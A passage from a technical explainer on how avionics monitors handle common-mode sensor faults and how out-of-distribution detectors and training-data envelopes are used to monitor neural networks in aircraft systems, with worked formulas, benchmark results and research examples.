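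This broke the assumption that a source stays excluded once a monitor has rejected it. The unit had detected the original fault correctly, and the aircraft had flown safely with it for four years, but the unit mishandled its earlier rejection of the accelerometer when its configuration changed. Testing one accelerometer fault at a time would not have revealed the error, because it required two faults in a particular order.

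### When the wrong sensors are the majority

A vote among three sensors works only if at least two are right. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 registered D-AXLA crashed near Perpignan, France, on a flight before its return from lease, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of findings by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, maintenance workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly shielding the angle-of-attack sensors, and water had entered at least two of the three. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reported that the workers rinsed the aircraft three days before the flight and that the water froze at cruising altitude.

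A post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe (2010) quotes a passage, apparently from the BEA report, that describes sensors 1 and 2 as blocked "at identical values". This is about the worst way for two sensors to fail in a voting system. If both sensors' vanes freeze at 4 degrees and the real angle then rises to 9, the median reading is still 4, and the only working sensor appears to be wrong by 5 degrees. If the computer rejects that sensor, the remaining two agree, so comparing them will never reveal a fault. Frozen values also pass range and rate checks.

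The crew were carrying out low-speed checks when the aircraft crashed. As an aircraft slows in level flight, its angle of attack rises, and the stall protection is supposed to respond. The angle-of-attack readings were stuck at a low value, so the flight computers could not detect the approaching stall.

On 5 November 2014, a similar fault had the opposite effect on a Lufthansa Airbus A321, registered D-AIDP. The *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, places the aircraft north-west of Pamplona, Spain, climbing towards 31,000 feet. The aircraft began to descend by itself and, according to AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* (2015), lost 4,000 feet. Nobody was hurt. The flight recorder showed that the left-hand sensor had stuck at 4.2 degrees after the aircraft climbed out of cloud at about 20,000 feet. Pen Test Partners, a computer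 security firm, writes that two sensors stuck and the system discarded the one valid reading.

EASA (2015) describes what appears to be the same event in a directive on replacing angle-of-attack sensors across the A320 family. Two blocked sensors activated the stall protection "while the Mach number increased". A wing stalls at a smaller angle at high Mach numbers, so the angle that triggers the protection has to be smaller too. The frozen reading was below this threshold earlier in the climb, but the threshold fell below the reading as the aircraft went faster, and the computers responded as if the aircraft were approaching a stall.

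In both cases, the check relied on faulty sensors being in the minority, and they were not. Designers rely on this because independent faults rarely coincide. Suppose each of three sensors has a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, each of the three pairs has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of failing in the same hour, for a total of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects two sensors, such as rinsing the aircraft without covering its vanes, double failures occur at about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times as often.

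Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Each of its three airspeed measurement systems used a pitot probe, a forward-facing tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. The BEA concluded in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had temporarily blocked the probes. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2009), which compares the accident with QF72, notes that the aircraft automatically transmitted maintenance messages showing inconsistent airspeeds before it crashed.

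The frozen vanes on the A320 and A321 gave matching readings, so the vote accepted them. On Air France 447, the monitoring detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but this didn't produce a correct airspeed. The probes were all exposed to the same ice, so the aircraft had no reliable measurement to fall back on. The assumption that weather would not disable several similar probes at once was wrong. There had been warnings. The ATSB says that messages of this kind had appeared on several flights near large cumulus clouds.

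In August 2009, as a precaution, EASA ordered airlines to replace Thales pitot probes on A330s and A340s with Goodrich probes. Probes that resist ice better reduce the chance of a shared failure, but they don't help the monitor detect one.

### Finding two bad sensors out of three

RECONFIGURE, a three-year European research project that began in January 2013, looked for ways to do that. Eight organisations tested their methods on its benchmark, a set of simulated faults that Goupil, Boada-Bauxell and colleagues describe in *AIRBUS efforts towards advanced real-time Fault Diagnosis and Fault Tolerant Control*. Part of the benchmark concerns undetected errors in airspeed and angle of attack. The simulated aircraft has three sensors for each, and between zero and six of them can fail at once. A sensor may develop a constant error, oscillate or jam.

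The monitor has to identify the faulty sensors and give the control laws an accurate value for each quantity. The benchmark limits the error in that value in steady and changing flight, at low and high speeds, and sets requirements for false alarms and missed detections. In a related scenario, the aircraft has lost all its airspeed and angle-of-attack data, and the pilots know it. Goupil and colleagues call such a loss extremely improbable, but say nobody can prove in theory that it is impossible.

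Wan, Keviczky and Verhaegen developed one method for the project, described in *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (2016). It compares each of the three sensors with a prediction from a model of the aircraft's motion, rather than with the other sensors. The model uses ground speed, pitch angle, pitch rate, acceleration and altitude. For each sensor, the monitor squares the differences between measurement and prediction, averages them over a short period and takes the square root. If the result exceeds a threshold, the monitor marks the sensor as faulty. It then averages the readings from the remaining healthy sensors and uses that value in its next prediction. Because each sensor is tested separately, two sensors with the same error cannot cause the monitor to reject a correct third one.

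Wind makes faulty airspeed readings hard to detect. If two airspeed readings suddenly fall by 40 knots, the probes may have iced up, or the aircraft may have flown into a tailwind. If the probes have iced up, an estimator that treats wind as unknown can still attribute the fall to a gust and adjust its prediction to match the false readings. The difference between the prediction and the readings then stays small, and the monitor misses the fault. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms in real gusts makes missed faults more likely.

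Wan and colleagues limit how strong the estimated wind can be and how quickly it can change. For example, if the estimated wind can change by at most 5 knots per second, the estimator can attribute only 5 knots of a sudden 40-knot fall to wind in the first second. The other 35 knots remain as a difference between measurement and prediction, which the monitor can detect. They show mathematically that these limits make the monitor more sensitive to faults large enough to reach them, and illustrate the benefit on a detailed Airbus simulator.

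The method can miss smaller faults at first. In the example, if two probes drifted together by 1 knot per second, the error would look like a plausible change in the wind until it exceeded the limit on wind speed. The method also assumes that the other measurements are correct, instead of assuming that most air data sensors are. On QF72, the faulty unit's inertial data were wrong too, and the ground speed it reported climbed to 1,000 knots and stayed there. The unit marked most of those data as invalid, so a model-based monitor could have ignored them, but without those markings it would have needed its own check.

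The European Union later funded a €760,000 EASA-managed project on the same problem, which Airbus carried out with Delft University of Technology between November 2022 and November 2024. According to EASA's leaflet, the aim was to detect or withstand consistent, simultaneous faults in several air data sensors, whether from contamination, severe fuselage damage or maintenance errors. The researchers were to build a database of realistic faults from failure analyses, incidents and airline flight data, then test the most promising monitors in simulation.

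The project required that new monitors not reduce the availability of existing flight control functions. A monitor that detects two frozen vanes is of little use if it also rejects working vanes in turbulence, so the project's later technical work includes the fault-free tests described earlier. EASA expects to use the findings when it considers changes to its certification standards and assesses manufacturers' new designs.

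## How do out-of-distribution detectors work?

Unlike the sensor checks described so far, an out-of-distribution detector compares an input with the data that the model learned from. It calculates a score s(x) for each input x and rejects the input if

s(x) > τ.

Here, a higher score means a less familiar input. Many papers use the opposite convention, which makes no practical difference.

Engineers usually choose the threshold τ using familiar data alone. They score inputs held out of training and set τ so that a chosen share of the scores, often 95%, falls below it. At 95%, the detector should reject about 5% of new inputs of the same kind, and conformal methods can turn that rate into a guarantee under certain assumptions. The share of unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch remains unknown. Unlike an avionics threshold, τ has no upper bound based on what the aircraft can tolerate, because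 nobody can calculate how unfamiliar an input must be before it becomes dangerous.

Detectors differ mainly in how they calculate s(x), and in whether they read the model's output, its internal features or the input itself.

### Reading the output

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. Its last layer produces a number fᵢ for each class i, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

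pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The classifier chooses the class with the largest pᵢ. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used that largest value, the maximum softmax probability, as a sign of familiarity. The score is

s(x) = 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ.

The maximum softmax probability takes almost no computation, and "A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" reports that it tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs. But it can also be high for nonsense. In the same paper, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average maximum probability of 91%. This happens partly because softmax exponentiates the logits, which turns a modest lead into near certainty. With three classes, logits of 6, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.995.

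Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits. If they are 10, 4 and 4 instead, the probability is still exactly 0.995. The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), keeps this information. In its simplest form it is

s(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ),

which gives about −6.0 for the first set of logits and −10.0 for the second, so the second input counts as more familiar. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of images for which this matters. One came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, which their classifier had learned from. The other was a photograph of a house number. The maximum softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

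The energy score misses any unfamiliar input that produces large logits. *TriScore* (2026) attributes some of these misses to classes that have larger logits than others even when the evidence for them is no stronger. An unfamiliar input that the network assigns to one of those classes will look too familiar, so the method subtracts an average for each class before calculating the energy. Neither score works for a model that outputs only a measurement, such as a distance, because it has no class logits.

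### Reading internal features

A network converts its input into lists of numbers called features before it produces an output. Inputs of the same class tend to have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new input's features, φ(x), are from those of the training data.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, do this with the Mahalanobis distance. They calculate the average features μ_c of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

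s(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training data vary little. The effect is easy to see in two dimensions, using raw inputs instead of features and a single class. Suppose a model takes airspeed and angle of attack, and its training data come mostly from level flight. Airspeed averages 250 knots with a standard deviation of 20, and angle of attack averages 4 degrees with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them is −0.9, because a faster aircraft needs a smaller angle to support its weight. If u and v are the numbers of standard deviations by which airspeed and angle exceed their averages, the formula becomes

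s = (u² + v² + 1.8uv) / 0.19.

If the data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a threshold of 5.99 accepts 95% of them. At 270 knots and 3 degrees, u = 1 and v = −1, so the score is 0.2 / 0.19 = 1.05 and the detector accepts the pair. At 270 knots and 5 degrees, u and v are both 1, so the score is 3.8 / 0.19 = 20 and the detector rejects the pair. Separate limits of 190 to 310 knots and 1 to 7 degrees would accept both pairs, because each value is only one standard deviation from its average. The rejected pair is rare in the training data but could still be correct, since an aircraft pulling out of a dive could produce it.

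The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of every class form a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. If a class's features form a ring instead, their average lies in the empty middle, and an input there gets a score of zero, which marks it as completely familiar. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested a trained network's features and found that they were not Gaussian. The detector's performance also varied widely with the type of unfamiliar image. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 9% of house numbers and 84% of photographs of places.

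Sun and colleagues avoid the assumption by measuring the distance to individual training examples. They scale each feature list to length 1, giving z, and use the distance to the k-th closest training example, z₍ₖ₎:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

The nearest-neighbour detector used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. With k = 1, a single odd training image would make everything near it look familiar. The detector accepted 29% of unfamiliar images, averaged over five sets, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis detector on the same network. But it has to store features for the whole training set, and it can raise false alarms in legitimate conditions that are rare in the data, because few training examples are nearby.

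A box abstraction is simpler still. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, run the training data through the network and record the outputs of the neurons in a chosen layer. For each class, they group similar examples from those the network classified correctly and store the lowest and highest value of each neuron in each group. These limits form a box. When a new input arrives, the monitor accepts it if

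lᵢ ≤ φᵢ(x) ≤ uᵢ for every neuron i

in at least one box for the class that the network has chosen. In their small example, the training inputs of one class produce values between 0 and 0.04 at the first neuron and between 0.27 and 0.39 at the second. If the network assigns a new input to that class but the first neuron's value is 0.3, the monitor rejects the input.

This method applies range checks inside a network and, like range checks on sensors, has the weakness of ignoring how values vary together. A box drawn around the level-flight data would therefore accept 270 knots and 5 degrees. Using several smaller boxes leaves less empty space inside them. The monitor's advantages are that it needs only two numbers per neuron for each box and never rejects an input used to build the boxes. Designers can widen the boxes to reduce false alarms.

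All these detectors depend on features that the network learned for another purpose. Training favors features that help with the network's task, so the network may discard the detail that makes an input unusual. The input's features then resemble those of ordinary inputs, and no distance or box calculated from them can reveal the difference.

### Reading the input itself

An autoencoder avoids that dependence because it is a separate network. Its encoder g compresses an input into a shorter list of numbers, and its decoder h tries to rebuild the input from that list. Engineers train it on familiar data only and use the reconstruction error as the score:

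s(x) = (1/n) ‖x − h(g(x))‖²,

where n is the number of values in the input. The idea is that an autoencoder will rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly because it has never practised on them.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that autoencoders can fail completely to detect anomalies, because they can accurately reconstruct inputs far from the training data. In one example, all the training points lie on a diagonal line in two dimensions, so an autoencoder can describe each with one number, its position along the line. The same network also perfectly reconstructs points on that line at any distance beyond the data. The paper proves that autoencoders without nonlinear layers always have such blind spots, and reports experiments in which nonlinear ones behave similarly. Autoencoders can also reconstruct inputs that lie in the gaps between groups of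 training data.

A linear autoencoder that compresses each input to one number shows how differently the methods behave on the level-flight example. Each threshold again accepts 95% of familiar data, and the autoencoder works in standard deviations.

| Airspeed and angle of attack | Separate limits | Mahalanobis score (threshold 5.99) | Reconstruction error (threshold 0.19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 knots, 3° | Accept | 1.05, accept | 0, accept |
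| 270 knots, 5° | Accept | 20, reject | 1, reject |
| 450 knots, −6° | Reject | 105, reject | 0, accept |

The autoencoder rebuilds the last pair exactly because it follows the usual pattern of higher speed and lower angle, even though both values are ten standard deviations from the average and a simple range check would catch them.

*Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (Denouden, Salay and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by also measuring how far an input's compressed numbers are from those of the training data. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) scores only the compressed numbers, and tests this on a prototype that steers an aircraft while taxiing. These changes help with inputs far from the training data, but Bouman and Heskes found that checking the compressed numbers doesn't always work, because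 an abnormal input can have the same ones as a normal input.

### How researchers score a detector

Two measures appear in most papers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one:

AUROC = P(s(x_unfamiliar) > s(x_familiar)).

Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. No threshold is involved.

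The other measure, the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR95), does fix a threshold. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The name is easy to misread because most OOD papers treat familiar inputs as the positive class, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts. In sensor-monitoring terms, FPR95 is the missed-detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

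Fault-detection engineers usually make the fault the positive class, so for them a false positive is a false alarm. Some work on monitoring neural networks follows the same convention, including Dario and colleagues' study of the runway finder. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but a "false-positive rate" of 5% could mean that a detector misses one unfamiliar input in twenty or that it rejects one good input in twenty.

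### Results on general benchmarks

Early results looked very good. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 95% for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. In 2018, Lee and colleagues reached 99% for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers by combining features from several layers and adjusting each image before scoring it. Without those two steps, their method reached 94%.

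Those comparisons were easy, though, because a house number looks nothing like a cat or a truck. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, separates two levels of difficulty. Near-OOD images show new kinds of object but otherwise resemble the familiar images. Far-OOD images also differ in obvious ways, such as style or type of scene. According to *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), most datasets researchers had used until then were far-OOD.

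*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports test results for a detector that compares images with written descriptions, using a model trained on both. Half of the tests use ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Type | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 other classes) | Near | 91.8% | 37.3% |
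| CIFAR-10 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Far | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-1k | NINCO (photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes) | Near | 84.2% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-1k | Textures (close-ups of surfaces) | Far | 96.7% | 18.2% |

Despite an AUROC of 84%, this detector accepted most of the NINCO images at the usual threshold. The labels "near" and "far" are also not entirely standard. *MM++* (2026) counts NINCO as far-OOD, so comparing results by dataset is safer.

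*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents the hardest recent test. The team looked for mistakes in ImageNet's validation set and found 655 photographs of objects that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish, that was originally labeled an electric ray. These images came through the same collection process as the familiar ones, so a detector can't rely on differences in source or style. The team tried 21 detectors on eight image classifiers. The best combination had an FPR95 of 64.4%, which means it accepted about 422 of the 655 images as familiar. Models that match images with text had an FPR95 of at least 51%, even with extra lists of words for unfamiliar objects.

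Newer methods don't always beat the oldest, maximum softmax probability. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares detectors with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. On near-OOD images, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 80.3% and the nearest-neighbour detector 80.2%. On far-OOD images, the nearest-neighbour detector did better, by 82.4% to 77.8%.

Reducing a detector's false alarms can make it miss many more out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *ICONIC-444* (2026) presents a dataset of 3.1 million images and reports results at two thresholds. A detector called GRAM missed 36% of near-OOD images on average when it accepted 95% of familiar ones, and 55% when it accepted 99%. It missed none of the most extreme images at either threshold.

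Some published gains also disappear when the unfamiliar data change. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, studied detectors that learn from examples of unfamiliar images. They first fitted each detector on half of an unfamiliar dataset and tested it on the other half. Then they fitted it on other unfamiliar datasets and tested it on the same images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, a detector that used all the network's features had an AUROC of 94.5% in the first test and 74.7% in the second. A score with no tuning reached 80.8%. The fitted detector had mostly learned to recognise one particular dataset rather than unfamiliar images. Lee and Kang found no such problem with the common practice of tuning a single number on a separate validation dataset. The second test is the relevant one for a monitor meant to catch inputs that nobody anticipated.

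### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Suppose a detector could identify every unfamiliar input perfectly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that it still wouldn't be a good safety monitor, because the purpose of the monitor is to stop wrong answers. In symbols, the scope of a model f is every input for which its answer matches the true answer Ω(x):

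D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

A perfect monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects all others, whereas a perfect OOD detector accepts every input from the same distribution as the training data.

The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is unclear. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and then 38%. The images do not become out-of-distribution at any obvious step. Rejecting every image at the first brightening step would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

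One study measured how many errors a perfect OOD detector would miss by simulating a detector that was given the true labels, "familiar" or "unfamiliar". The study tested it with two network designs on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which included new classes, altered images and images deliberately changed to fool the network. The perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of the tests with new classes, and it missed more in the other tests. The study also compared six real detectors and found that their ranking changed when it counted errors caught instead of unfamiliar images caught. For that comparison, the study chose each detector's threshold using the test results, which a designer would not have before deployment.

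The 7% figure depends on how many unfamiliar images the tests contain, and there could be far fewer in normal operation. Suppose one input in 100 is unfamiliar and the model always gets it wrong, while it gets 5% of familiar inputs wrong. Out of 10,000 inputs, the model makes 100 errors on unfamiliar inputs and 495 on familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch 100 of the 595 errors, or about 17%.

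Nobody can calculate a model's scope during operation, because that would require the true answer for each input. Researchers can calculate it on labelled test data, so Guérin and colleagues' argument is mainly about how to evaluate detectors. The detectors can stay much the same, though the team slightly improved a box monitor by leaving out misclassified training images. It then caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision.

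Definitions of the term vary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out of scope if the network's internal features lack the content that its final layer relies on, even if the network's answer happens to be right.

### Three kinds of threat

Dario and colleagues combine these ideas by dividing dangerous inputs into three groups, each with its own kind of monitor.

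| Threat | Example for the runway finder | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| ODD violation: the input is outside the permitted operating conditions | The aircraft is rolling by 15 degrees, and the limit is 10 | Rules applied to position, attitude and other measurements |
| OOD input: conditions are permitted, but the input is unlike the training data | The runway has an unusual surface that no training image shows | A comparison of the input with the training data |
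| In-distribution error: the input is permitted and familiar, but the model is wrong | An ordinary image in which the network puts the box in the wrong place | A check on the model's internal features or output |

This division changes which methods count as OOD detectors. Of the methods above, only the autoencoder works from the input alone. Although the inventors of the softmax, energy, Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and box methods mostly presented them as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, Dario and colleagues put them in the third group. They point out that an abnormal internal feature may mean that the input is strange or that the network processed an ordinary input incorrectly, and the feature alone doesn't show which.

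The groups are less distinct in practice than in theory. The division assumes that all the training data lie inside the ODD, so the team first had to remove the runway images from outside the approach cone. Fog also violates the ODD, but an ODD monitor without weather data misses it.

### The case for rejecting anyway

A reasonable reply to Guérin and colleagues is that rejecting unfamiliar inputs is a precaution, not a prediction of error. The model may give the right answer on an input unlike anything in its training or test data, but nobody has evidence that it will, so the designers have no grounds for relying on it. A detector that reads only the input can reject such inputs without information about where the model fails. It also stays valid if engineers retrain the network on the same data, even though the model's scope changes with every new version.

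Dario and colleagues' input monitor rejected many altered images that the runway finder had handled correctly. They consider this acceptable because such alterations are relatively rare in practice, but how rare they are depends on where the aircraft flies. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, rejecting all of them loses at most 0.1% of the system's output. If a tenth of landings take place in haze that the training data didn't include, the same policy could make the system unavailable for a tenth of landings, even if the network would have found the runway every time.

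The precaution also works only if the detector recognises unfamiliar inputs, and the best current detectors still miss many near-OOD images. It does not protect against errors on familiar inputs. Reducing those errors requires a more accurate model or a monitor that checks the model's answers.

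## Can range checks on the training data do the same job?

A simpler way to spot unfamiliar inputs is to record the lowest and highest value of each input parameter in the training data and reject anything outside those limits. The region inside them is the training-data envelope. In this simplest form it is a box, and an input x passes if

lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every parameter i,

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest recorded values.

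A range check on the training data uses the same formula as a range check on an aircraft sensor, but its limits depend on what the data happen to include, not on what is physically possible.

Engineers like the box because it is easy to understand, test and run. If a monitor rejects an image because the aircraft was 62 metres above the ground and the limit is 50, a pilot or an accident investigator can understand why. An engineer can test each limit with one value just inside it and one just outside, so 20 parameters with two limits each need 80 tests. Checking an input takes only 40 comparisons. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify monitors made of fixed rules like these, which is much harder to do with a neural network.

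### Setting the limits

With enough data, the recorded extremes cause few false alarms. Suppose N training values and one new value all come independently from the same continuous distribution. The new value is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 values, and it falls outside the limits only if it is the highest or the lowest. This gives

P(false alarm) = 2 / (N + 1),

or about 0.2% per parameter for 1,000 training values.

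Training data are rarely independent, though. The runway finder's training images, for example, show only 22 runways. If a property such as surface colour depends entirely on the runway, the images provide only 22 independent values. A new runway then has a 2 in 23 chance, about 9%, of falling outside the limits.

One bad record can also make a limit too wide. If the training data included uncleaned records from QF72, the upper limit for angle of attack would be about 50.6 degrees, and the box would accept that false reading. Engineers can avoid this by cutting off the most extreme 1% of training values, but the monitor will then reject about 1% of familiar inputs.

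### What a box lets in

A box doesn't capture correlations, as the level-flight example showed, or gaps in the middle of the data. Suppose a team photographs runways only from 07:00 to 09:00 and from 17:00 to 19:00. The box spans 07:00 to 19:00, so it accepts a landing at noon, although no training picture shows midday light.

The empty space grows quickly with the number of parameters. Suppose the training data fill a ball that just touches every side of the box. The ball's share of the box's volume is

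πⁿᐟ² / (2ⁿ · Γ(n/2 + 1)),

where n is the number of parameters and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

| Parameters | Share of the box that the data fill |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 0.0000025% |

With 20 parameters, the box defined by the range checks has about 40 million times the volume of the region the data cover. Its corners are about 4.5 times as far from the centre as the furthest training point.

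These are shares of volume, not probabilities. Real inputs don't spread evenly through a box, and the physics of flight rules out many of its corners, so inputs may never fall there in normal operation. But a sensor fault can produce those combinations, and the box will accept them if each value is within its own limits.

### Tighter envelopes

The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. A new input lies inside the hull if it equals some weighted average of the training points, which a computer can check by solving an optimisation problem. The hull follows correlations better than a box does, but it still includes interior gaps where there is no training data.

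In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness using data from VCAS, a research system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They left out all the records from one region, built envelopes from a sample of the rest, and tested them on points from the missing region. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of those points.

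With many parameters, the hull has the opposite problem and rejects familiar inputs. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) used features from a network trained on ImageNet to check how many test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30, so a monitor using the 30-feature hull would have rejected 99% of familiar images. For points spread evenly through a ball, a formula the paper cites implies that a hull in 100 dimensions would need roughly 10¹³ training points to contain most new points.

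Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will do well. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of this because he found that most test samples lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks. But he agrees that the hull is the wrong criterion, because closeness to the training data was a better guide to accuracy. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the intuitive reason that a model may do better on a point just outside the hull, close to known examples, than on one inside it where examples are sparse. According to the same paper, though, points outside the hull are probably harder in most practical cases.

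A monitor can check for nearby data by dividing each parameter's range into intervals and accepting an input only if the resulting cell it falls in contains enough training records. This catches gaps in the data and is easy to explain, but each added parameter multiplies the number of cells. Four parameters with ten intervals each make 10,000 cells, so the 622,110 records in the full VCAS dataset would average 62 per cell. With 16 parameters, the same records could occupy at most one cell in 16 billion. Many inputs similar to the training data would fall in empty cells and cause false alarms.

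Christensen and colleagues instead place a smooth bump, called a kernel, around each training record. Its height αᵢ(x) is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the bumps into one score,

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x)),

and accept the input if the score reaches a threshold. If two nearby records each contribute 0.6 and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. Records with close neighbours get wider bumps, while isolated records get narrow ones, which limits the influence of a stray point.

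In the missing-region test, this method wrongly accepted 4.2% of the points. Adding examples from the region, marked as forbidden, reduced the share to 0.55%. The method is reproducible because the same records give the same envelope in any order, but it is sensitive to the width of the bumps when data are sparse. In one test with five parameters and a fixed threshold, the calculated region overlapped the true one by at most 3% at the default width and by up to 59% at a narrower width.

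| Envelope | Work for each input | Explanation of a rejection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Two comparisons per parameter | This parameter is outside this limit | Accepts empty corners and gaps |
| Convex hull | An optimisation over the training records | No weighted average of the records equals this input | Accepts gaps, and rejects familiar inputs when there are many parameters |
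| Occupied cells | One table look-up | Too few records have this combination of values | Needs too much data when there are many parameters |
| Kernels | A distance to every stored record, unless engineers add shortcuts | The nearest records are this far away | Depends on the width of the kernels |

### Range checks for images

A range check on raw pixel values is almost useless. Over thousands of varied training pictures, nearly every pixel will have been both very dark and very bright, so the check would accept random noise.

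Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, avoid this by checking the flight conditions and a few summary properties of each picture. Their neural network looks for people on a landing pad, so that an air taxi will not come down on them, and they tested it on a drone. The network's limits are narrower than the aircraft's:

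| Condition | Limits for the aircraft | Limits for the network | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | Changes the size of people in the image |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Can cause motion blur |
| Camera angle | Within 45° of vertical | Within 10° of vertical | Changes how people look from above |
| Position | Inside the airfield | Inside four overlapping zones of the airfield | Changes the background |

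These are ordinary range checks on measurements that don't come from the camera. For example, the monitor calculates height above ground by subtracting the terrain height on a map from the satellite navigation altitude.

For the picture itself, Torens and colleagues calculate four properties, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the average grey level divided by its maximum, 255.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour, also divided by 255. Haze tends to lower it.
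- Entropy measures how varied the grey levels are, and stands in for contrast. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i, the entropy is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8. A plain grey picture gives 0, and one that is half black and half white gives 0.125.
- Edge amount is the share of pixels where a filter finds an abrupt change from the neighbouring pixels. Blur lowers it.

Engineers can set fixed limits on these properties to remove very dark or badly blurred pictures. Torens and colleagues also derive limits from the training images. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to each property and cut off the extremes where there are too few examples to trust the network. They can also replace the four separate limits with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between the properties.

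Separate limits add up to more false alarms than each one suggests. If four independent properties each reject 1% of familiar images, the share that fails at least one test is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%.

If each range check rejects 1% of images and the checks are independent, checking 16 properties would reject about 15% of images in total. To keep the total at 1% with four properties, each check could reject only about 0.25%. Correlation between the checks reduces the total, which would be just 1% if every check rejected the same 1% of images.

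The rejection rate can be higher than 3.9%. Dario and colleagues used the same four properties with a cut-off of about 1%, and their monitor rejected 19% of the unaltered test images. The 3.9% calculation assumes that new images resemble the training images, but these showed different runways, and some were taken from outside the approach cone.

The properties also contain almost no information about what the picture shows. Turning a picture upside down leaves all four unchanged, so the monitor would accept it. Checks like these can detect overexposure or heavy blur, but an unfamiliar object on the landing pad may barely change the properties.

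### Specified limits and recorded limits

Limits can come from a specification, which defines where the system is supposed to work, or from the data, which show where engineers have examples. Torens and colleagues based their limits on the available training data and engineering judgement.

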